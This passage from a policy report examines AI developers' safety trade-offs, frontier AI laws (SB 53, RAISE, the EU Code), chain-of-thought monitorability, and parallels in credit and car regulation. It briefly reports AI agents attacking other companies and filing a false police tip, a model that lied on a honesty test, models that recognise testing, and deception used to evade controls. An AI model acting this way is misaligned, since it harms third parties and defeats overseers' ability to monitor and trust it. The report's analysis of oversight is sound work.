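While OpenAI had no new top model, its competitors kept releasing theirs. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

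The method suits a company that lets people download its models. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and anyone who has them can run the model without a filter. The downloaded model still lacks the knowledge that Moonshot left out of its training, although a determined user could train it on that material.

Moonshot probably lost few sales. Most customers do not choose a general-purpose model for its skill at attacking computers, though some security firms might. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* cites a ranking in which Kimi K3.1 Pro led all models with downloadable weights by early December. Moonshot may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments nervous about Chinese AI. Still, developers' sacrifices of capability are rarely measured, and losing 9.5 points in one dangerous skill is a modest sacrifice when anybody can copy the model.

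### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei disclosed three delays. Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and it had limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, correctly reported the six weeks as a delay to pre-training, while CyberScoop (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported them as a delay to the model's release.

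Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was transferring more than 100 others. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) considered this a further sacrifice that the post's title left out. The transfers could be the larger sacrifice, because they have no end date, while the training delay may end in January.

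Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it would be giving up half of it. METR, cited by Ortutay, estimated that the company was also improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay meant losing about as much progress as the company had previously made in three months.

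The sacrifice looks smaller in money. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent from its third-quarter pace, six weeks without it would cost about $750 million, less than half a per cent of the roughly $210 billion Anthropic had after its share sale. The company would lose much more if customers left for a better model during the delay. But it could keep selling and improving its existing models, and use the idle chips for other work.

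Amodei also wants the law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. He proposes requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help create the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a wait the company would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

Anthropic announced these delays voluntarily, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted them. But the company had several reasons to want a reputation for caution. Prominent safety researchers had broken with it, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. New laws were also more likely, because Democrats had just won the House of Representatives and their leader,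 Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a priority. A company that already follows the rules it proposes is better placed to influence the final version.

Amodei gave another commercial reason, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who came to Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a delay can help Anthropic hire better people while putting pressure on its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to fit in. He also thinks Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which does more harm than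 good if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors clearly did not panic, but the rise does not show that they were rewarding safety. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, so large swings were to be expected.

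### Why did the restraint come when it did?

Google's late report and Anthropic's policy change came before the incidents of summer 2026, while the pauses, the shelved model and the removal of training data came after. The incidents probably made caution more profitable, because once OpenAI's models had attacked another company, a second accident could have driven away more of its customers and led to stricter laws.

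The same incidents also made regulation more likely, and we cannot separate the two effects in these cases. The models were also becoming more dangerous. A developer whose standards never changed would still have delayed more launches in late 2026 than in early 2025, because more of its models would have failed to meet those standards.

A lead over rivals seems to make it easier for developers to put safety first. Anthropic said in February that it would delay only if it was ahead, and by November it had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and completed a record share sale. But a lead is not necessary. OpenAI shelved a model while it was losing ground to Anthropic, and Moonshot gave up some capability while its best model was months behind the best American models.

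The delays were also short. The longest one with a known end lasted about seven weeks, and Anthropic planned one of at least six weeks. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if a problem took a year to fix, or if a competitor used the time to take its largest customers.

Undisclosed cases could make developers' record look better or worse. A company has an obvious reason to hide a skipped test, but it may also keep quiet about a delay that would worry investors. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points", while Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. To settle this, outsiders would need to know which launches executives approved even though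 safety staff wanted to delay them.

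## Do safety standards and laws change what AI developers build?

Standards and laws have changed what AI developers publish, and probably some of the tests they run. There is less evidence that they have changed a model's design or launch, and most of that evidence comes from rules that named a specific feature or output. The main laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and the European Union, mostly require developers to manage and disclose risks, and leave design decisions to the developers.

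### Four things a rule can change

If a government orders developers to deal with AI agents that exceed their permissions, a developer might add a page on permissions to its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It might start testing whether its agents log in to outside services without asking, hold back a model that does so too often, or change the design so that the shop's refund agent cannot log in anywhere until the manager approves. Publishing the page is by far the cheapest of these, and a developer can do it without doing any of the rest.

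Comparing developers' behaviour before and after an AI safety law is weak evidence of the law's effect, because legislators largely copied what companies were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the EU's safety measures with companies' own documents and found precedents for most of the measures.

Suppose eight of ten large developers test for a risk before a law requires it, and all ten do afterwards. Compliance is perfect, but at most two developers started testing because the law took effect. If the number also rose from four to five among ten smaller developers that the law exempts, one of the two large developers would probably have started anyway. This comparison can also miss a real effect of the law, because companies often adapt while legislators are still drafting.

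Comparing what developers do before and after a law takes effect can mislead, as it would for 2026. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for frontier models. Within two months, OpenAI had slowed its training and shelved a finished model, and Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own. The attack explains these changes much better than the Commission's new power does, and OpenAI gave it as the reason for slowing down.

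### How well do developers keep voluntary commitments?

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to let outsiders test their models and to protect the models' weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still be keeping its commitment, but outsiders cannot check because it has not disclosed how it protects its weights.

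Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 companies made another voluntary promise, this time to maintain and follow such frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on and a suggested improvement.

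Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (what the company does about a risk) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
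| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The benchmark is demanding, and one of the researchers had led the work that produced it. A low score against nuclear-industry practice is unsurprising in a field this young. The comparison with best practice is harder to dismiss, because each practice in the right-hand column was already in use at one or more companies. The gap is widest in governance, even though appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor requires no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

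Two of the weaknesses directly concern human control. Most companies offered research plans rather than working safeguards for the risk of losing control of a model. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could order them. A developer with such a framework can release almost any model without breaking its commitments. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could all fall together.

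Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limit, because it grades companies on how much they disclose about their models. Its 2025 edition graded 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, partly because the researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

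### What happens when a framework gets in the way?

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases documented by The Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants tighter rules.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. According to The Midas Project, that should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in its own safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Adler read the framework and found no ambiguity.

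The same month, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material improvement. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led The Midas Project to suspect that users had been running an unannounced model all along.

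xAI had set itself a numerical limit, promising not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. xAI may have adjusted the model to pass, which would be a small case of a standard changing a product, or it may have been lucky.

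The xAI dispute is easier for an outsider to settle than the OpenAI one. xAI's figure of 71.9 was clearly above the limit of 50, so xAI had to argue about which models the rule covered. The OpenAI dispute depended on the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written and would also interpret.

Anthropic's case shows how a strict rule about releases can put pressure on a company's testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the pause commitment that the company dropped in February, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company that must stop when it fails its own test has a reason to choose an easier one, which is a good argument for having someone else run the tests.

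### What the frontier laws require

California's SB 53 made these frameworks a legal requirement for some developers. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff, the law covers developers that have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk of AI systems evading their developers' control.

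Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a model can do damage before it goes on sale. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

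New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar, but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The EU's AI Act goes further by obliging companies that provide the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about what this means in practice. A Code of Practice published by the European Commission (2025) fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta declined, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

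A signatory to the Code must run state-of-the-art tests and usually has to let independent evaluators test each new frontier model too. It must send the Commission's AI Office a "Model Report" explaining why the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory cannot proceed until it has reduced them, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. On paper, the Code therefore constrains release decisions, whereas SB 53 does so only if a developer's own framework does.

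But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to define measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin. A strict developer and a lax one could test the same model, comply fully with the Code and reach opposite decisions. The Code also lists possible safeguards, such as filtering training data or limiting access to vetted users, but developers choose which to use.

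AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably shift developers towards safer practices. This prediction is hard to check because the full reports are confidential. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported tests with the Code's standard for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability by giving it more time, better tools or extra training. It records, for example, higher computing limits in hacking tests. The comparison can reveal gaps in developers' testing, but it cannot show that the Code closed any of them, because developers had good reasons to use these methods before the Code existed.

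#### What a breach costs

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3 per cent of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

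The difference matters for the kind of developer described earlier, which would not pay $100 million for a safety programme worth only $60 million to it. If a law required the programme, the developer would comply once the expected fine exceeded the remaining $40 million. A single $1 million fine would be too small even if it were certain. A $2 billion fine would be enough if the chance of paying it were above 2 per cent.

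A public finding that a company broke the law could cost the company more than the fine, by alarming customers or supporting a lawsuit. But someone would first have to establish a breach, and Stelling and colleagues think it's still unclear what would count as one under SB 53. That law was already in force when the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose.

SB 53 also punishes developers for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document much thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Any careful lawyer would probably have recommended this approach. The law did change what Anthropic published, but it may not cover the company's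 most specific commitments.

### Laws about design

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down covered frontier models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure instead.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, sort job candidates or help run critical infrastructure. Article 13 requires companies to design these systems so that the businesses using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a system while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it.

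A bank's credit-scoring system is therefore covered, while the clothing shop's refund agent almost certainly is not. But Article 13 does not require the bank's supplier to use a model that is interpretable by design. Rudin's readable scorecards would be an easy way to comply, but a supplier could also try an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation and a good manual. Article 14 has a similar weakness, because a supplier can build an excellent override button and the bored clerk will still approve everything.

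Neither article applies yet. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the requirements for human oversight. The duties for AI built into regulated products begin in August 2028. Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks the EU has merely bought time. Systems already on sale when the duties begin will mostly be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, so the first effects may still be slow to appear.

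| Rule | Documents | Tests | Release | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Framework, incident reports | Those the developer's framework promises | As the framework promises | No specific duty |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More detailed framework, faster incident reports | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | No specific duty |
| EU Code (enforceable since August 2026) | Framework, confidential Model Report | State-of-the-art tests, usually with outside evaluators | Only if risks meet the developer's own criteria | "Appropriate" safeguards of the developer's choice |
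| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Technical file, instructions for users | Tests before sale | No sale until the system complies | Interpretable output; people can oversee, override and stop the system |

### Products that changed because of a rule

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to be designed to tell people in the EU that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers the refund agent, so the shop may need to add a line at the top of the agent's emails. This changes the product, but it does not help anyone understand why the boots did not qualify for a refund.

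Regulators have forced larger changes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In January 2026, after xAI's Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, the social network X announced that it would block users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear wherever such pictures are illegal. X also imposed other limits worldwide, which the public outcry might explain, but the block that depends on local law is much easier to attribute to the law.

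The EU has since widened its own restrictions. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that the 2026 amendments cover non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A law can address the harm to victims, which is an externality that the market will not correct.

Some companies respond to regulation by keeping a product out of a region. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming models that process both images and text in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models then excluded people and companies based there. The dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, and Meta did not make the models any easier to understand or control.

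China is the clearest case of a state shaping how language models behave. Developers there must register public chatbots before launch. A technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, although this has no obvious appeal to customers. The purpose is largely censorship, so the content is a poor example for safety rules, but the method worked because the authorities specified the behaviour, set numerical thresholds and could keep a product off the market. The 5 per cent ceiling also limits the alignment tax, because developers can't pass the test with a model that refuses everything.

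In all these cases a regulator could tell whether a product complied by inspecting it, for example by seeing whether it had an age check. It is much harder to tell whether a chain of thought shows how a model actually reached its answer, and no government has yet set a minimum standard for this.

### Must developers report that a model's reasoning has become harder to read?

Developers that have signed the EU's Code probably must report when a model's reasoning becomes harder for people to read. Their Model Report has to include whatever the AI Office needs to understand material changes in systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* gives examples, including information about how well safeguards work, such as whether the model's chain of thought is "less legible by humans", and a new architecture that makes a model substantially more efficient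 or capable.

A looped design like the one reported for GPT-6 Astra could fall under both. Because these are examples, a developer could still argue that a particular loss of legibility was too small to matter. Constantin says the Code turns the researchers' 2025 request for reports on monitorability into a filing with the AI Office, which is broadly right but overstates how firm the duty is.

A developer acting in good faith may send its full report up to 15 working days late, but only if it immediately provides an interim version with this information and its reasons for proceeding. Independent evaluators should also get free access to the chains of thought, including those of the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The AI Office and a few outside experts may therefore learn things about a model's reasoning that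 the shop's manager will not.

But the Code sets no minimum level of readability and does not forbid a developer from making a model less readable than its previous one. SB 53 has no comparable provision. The industry's own norms deal more directly with how developers train their models. The Frontier Model Forum recommended in January 2026 that developers should prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice, but only "all else equal", a condition that rarely holds when a rival is about to launch.

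In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat keeping models' reasoning readable as a coordination problem, like the races between developers described earlier, because less readable designs may be cheaper. A voluntary agreement might survive if the monitorability tax, the added cost of readable reasoning, is small, but a large one could require national law or an international treaty. They want governments to start building ways to verify compliance now, because a rule is useless if nobody can tell who is breaking it.

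In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it, and that developers must not gain capability at the expense of "scrutability", meaning how far people can examine what a system did. They start from the summer's incidents, which also included an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a real police department. After such an incident, investigators need to know whether the system misunderstood its task or knowingly broke the rules, but they can't question a network of weights as they would an employee.

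A ban on making models any harder to scrutinise is attractive in principle but would be difficult to apply literally. Better pre-training seems to let models do more without writing out their reasoning, so the ban might block nearly every more capable model. A workable law would need a threshold, such as requiring monitors to catch a certain share of planted misbehaviour. Developers would then have to keep adding safeguards until a new model met it. Regulators would also have to update the test often, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

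Current laws do little to preserve evidence about AI incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. Under the EU Code, developers should also analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident, and keep documents for at least five years.

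Even in Europe, the duty to report has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt, the company is not critical infrastructure, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Code fills this gap for its signatories, who must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

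### Do the rules backfire?

Compliance costs take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites the Commission's estimate that the Act will add €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. For one such system, that is 2.4 to 4 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns €1 million, and at most 0.004 per cent for a company that earns €1 billion. Nobody can measure the actual costs until the duties apply.

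The objection is weaker against the frontier laws. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the Code lets smaller firms file simpler reports. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that unless the Commission updates the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training calculations, it could cover hundreds of models within a few years, most of them far from the frontier.

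AI may make compliance cheaper, since much of the work is compiling and summarising documents. The Institute for Law & AI, which Winter directs, describes a proposal to delay certain rules until an AI tool can do the compliance work cheaply, for example at no more than $10,000 per model (LawAI 2026). That would keep the rules from shielding the largest companies from competition. It would not help with a compulsory three-month wait before release, because better software would not reduce the cost of waiting. The institute's staff also want faster action on some points. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold, who runs its American policy work, called companies' voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for compulsory ones, with powers to investigate.

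Laws could also freeze today's weak practices in place. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best standard. For example, a 2023 rule requiring developers to grade their models' reasoning step by step would now require something OpenAI avoids, because supervising reasoning can teach models to mislead. The Code addresses this problem by requiring the "state of the art", a standard that rises when any developer improves. Copying the best existing practices would nearly triple the median framework's score, so this requirement could improve safety frameworks considerably if the AI Office enforced it. The Code's chairs wanted the office's safety unit to have 100 people. They also wanted the text reviewed about every two years, though frontier developers now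 replace their best models within months.

There is little evidence that rules push AI development elsewhere. The EU's rules apply to models sold in the EU wherever they are trained, so a company cannot escape them by moving its offices. A firm may give up some European customers, as Meta did when it withheld its models, but Meta was already developing those models in the United States. Customers may switch systems more readily than developers relocate. A European bank that finds approved credit-scoring systems too expensive could go back to a simple scorecard, which in this case would leave it with a system its staff can read.

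## Did standards change what other industries built?

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to tell whether they change the systems developers build, but lenders, carmakers, app developers and aircraft manufacturers have been subject to comparable rules for years. Safety rules and ratings clearly changed cars, and US credit law probably kept many lending models simple. In both cases, outsiders could check something specific about the product. EU data protection law made apps less intrusive but may have prevented many new ones. Aviation rules also influenced the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in a way that contributed to 346 deaths.

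### Credit: a reason for every refusal

Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, US lenders have had to tell applicants why they refused them credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender also can't leave out a factor that was one of the main reasons for the refusal.

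A scorecard makes this easy. Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 160:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 100 |
| Share of credit limit used | 25 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 45 |
| Recent credit applications | 45 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 245 |

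The CFPB lets lenders choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. Here those are the share of the limit used (30 points short) and the length of credit history (20 points short), so a notice with two reasons would name them. The CFPB also lets lenders compare the applicant with all applicants, in which case payment history (30 points short) would replace length of credit history. So even with a model that anyone can read, the lender has some choice about which reasons to give.

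Neural networks make it harder to give applicants sensible reasons for credit decisions. In a scorecard, an improvement always earns the same number of points. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) contrasts this with flexible models, in which the same change can raise one person's score and lower another's. A lender using such a model might tell an applicant that heavy card use had counted against her, and her score might then fall when she paid off her cards.

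The credit bureau Equifax designed its NeuroDecision network so that each factor can move the score in only one direction, a property called monotonicity. The network has no "negative paths". A path runs from a factor through one or more neurons to the score, and the sign of the product of its weights gives the direction of its effect. For example, weights of 2 and −3 make a negative path. If every path from "payments made on time" is positive, and each neuron's output rises with its input, then paying on time can never lower the score.

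The law seems to have influenced this design. Equifax (2018) called explaining the basis for an outcome "a necessary regulatory requirement", and Equifax's *How Neural Network Models Put Financial Services Within Reach* maintains that neural networks could not produce the required reasons until its data scientists constrained them. Equifax sells the product, so its account deserves some suspicion. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) found that unconstrained models gave consumers nonsensical reasons in all four cases it examined, though the method it tested was also Equifax's. Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo also favored constraints in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). They constrained six of the ten factors in their example and argued that all credit models should have such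 constraints where people expect a factor to work in one direction.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) goes further and describes these constraints as essential to the legal requirements for lending models, which overstates the rule on refusals. The CFPB's commentary never mentions them, and it lets a lender give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short. Lenders also have other reasons to use the constraints. Supervisors like models that make economic sense, and *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that constraints can improve predictions from small samples. Scorecards are older than the law, so the law's main effect was probably to make them harder to replace. Interpretable models of credit data are also about as accurate as opaque ones, which gave lenders less reason to switch.

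A one-directional model can still produce a misleading notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines Nair's method, which takes the difference in risk between the applicant and an approved applicant and divides it among the factors. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent applications add 2.5. The method gives 2 of the 4 joint points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, she would have no reason from the notice to check it. A scorecard avoids this problem because it scores each factor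 separately and adds the scores.

Lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit survived a broad retreat from fair-lending regulation in 2025 and 2026. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that complex algorithms were no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it abolished the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended to discriminate. Shanklin and colleagues note that neither change affected the duty to explain refusals.

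Two groups sued in October to restore the protections that the new rule removed or narrowed (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). In November, the campaign group Better Markets complained that another federal bank regulator's AI guidance failed to address the risks of algorithms refusing credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*). Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, which would help the applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

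The federal rule is strong because it requires a lender to explain its decision in an individual applicant's case. Applicants know their own finances, so they can sometimes spot a false reason, and they can sue. A lender can't satisfy them with a general policy on explainability.

### Cars: a mandate and a published score

Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, which helps the driver keep it on the road. It went on sale in the United States in 1997, according to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In 2007 the agency made ESC compulsory. The rule phased in over the 2009 to 2011 model years and covered all new light vehicles from 2012.

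In the rule's test, a machine steers the car sharply one way and then the other at 80 kilometres an hour. One second after the steering returns to straight, the car must be turning no faster than 35 per cent of its peak rate, and after 1.75 seconds no faster than 20 per cent. Manufacturers certify their own cars, but NHTSA buys some from dealers and tests them.

NHTSA's researchers measured ESC's effect by comparing the same models before and after they got it. They also counted crashes that ESC could hardly affect, such as being hit while stopped. Suppose a model had 100 loss-of-control crashes and 200 of these other crashes before it got ESC, and 60 and 240 afterwards. The ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so ESC appears to have halved loss-of-control crashes. Heavier traffic would raise both counts, leaving the ratio roughly the same. Using this kind of comparison, NHTSA found that ESC cut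 fatal rollovers by 56 per cent in cars and 74 per cent in light trucks and vans.

NHTSA estimates that ESC saved more than 7,000 lives between 2011 and 2015. Not all of these can be attributed to the rule, because manufacturers were already fitting ESC voluntarily. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved Annually by Electronic Stability Control* (2011) estimates that ESC saved 487 lives in 2007 and 684 in 2009, before the rule had fully taken effect. The annual figure rose to 1,580 in 2014, according to IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* (2016), but some of that increase would have happened without the rule.

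The mandate's effect depends on how many cars would have lacked ESC without it. When NHTSA wrote the rule, manufacturers already planned to fit ESC to 71 per cent of their 2011 models. NHTSA expected the technology to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. The agency credited the rule itself with about 1,500 to 2,500 of those lives, mainly by extending ESC to the remaining 29 per cent. This forecast depends on carmakers' plans, but it separates the law's effect from the existing trend towards ESC much better than a count of lives saved does.

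Published ratings had pushed carmakers in the same direction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, buys cars, crashes them and publishes the results, but it cannot ban a car. For 2007 models, it made electronic stability control (ESC) a condition of its top safety award.

The institute's ratings also changed the structure of cars. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. It tested eleven luxury models first, and only three scored "good" or "acceptable". Manufacturers strengthened their designs, and good scores soon became common. Then the institute tried the same test on the passenger side. Of seven small SUVs with good scores on the driver's side, only one also scored "good" on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had reinforced only the side that the institute tested, and they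 started to fix the passenger side after the institute began rating it too.

In an earlier IIHS study of side crashes, drivers of cars rated "good" were 70 per cent less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side than drivers of cars rated "poor". The researchers adjusted for the driver's age and the car's weight, and included only cars with side airbags, so airbags alone do not explain the difference. Careful drivers may still choose safer cars, but a driver's care has less effect on surviving a crash than on avoiding one.

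The mandate was most useful for cars whose buyers would not have paid for electronic stability control (ESC). Ratings could set stricter standards than the law and be updated more quickly, but they were least helpful to buyers who ignored them.

### Apps and websites: more privacy, fewer newcomers

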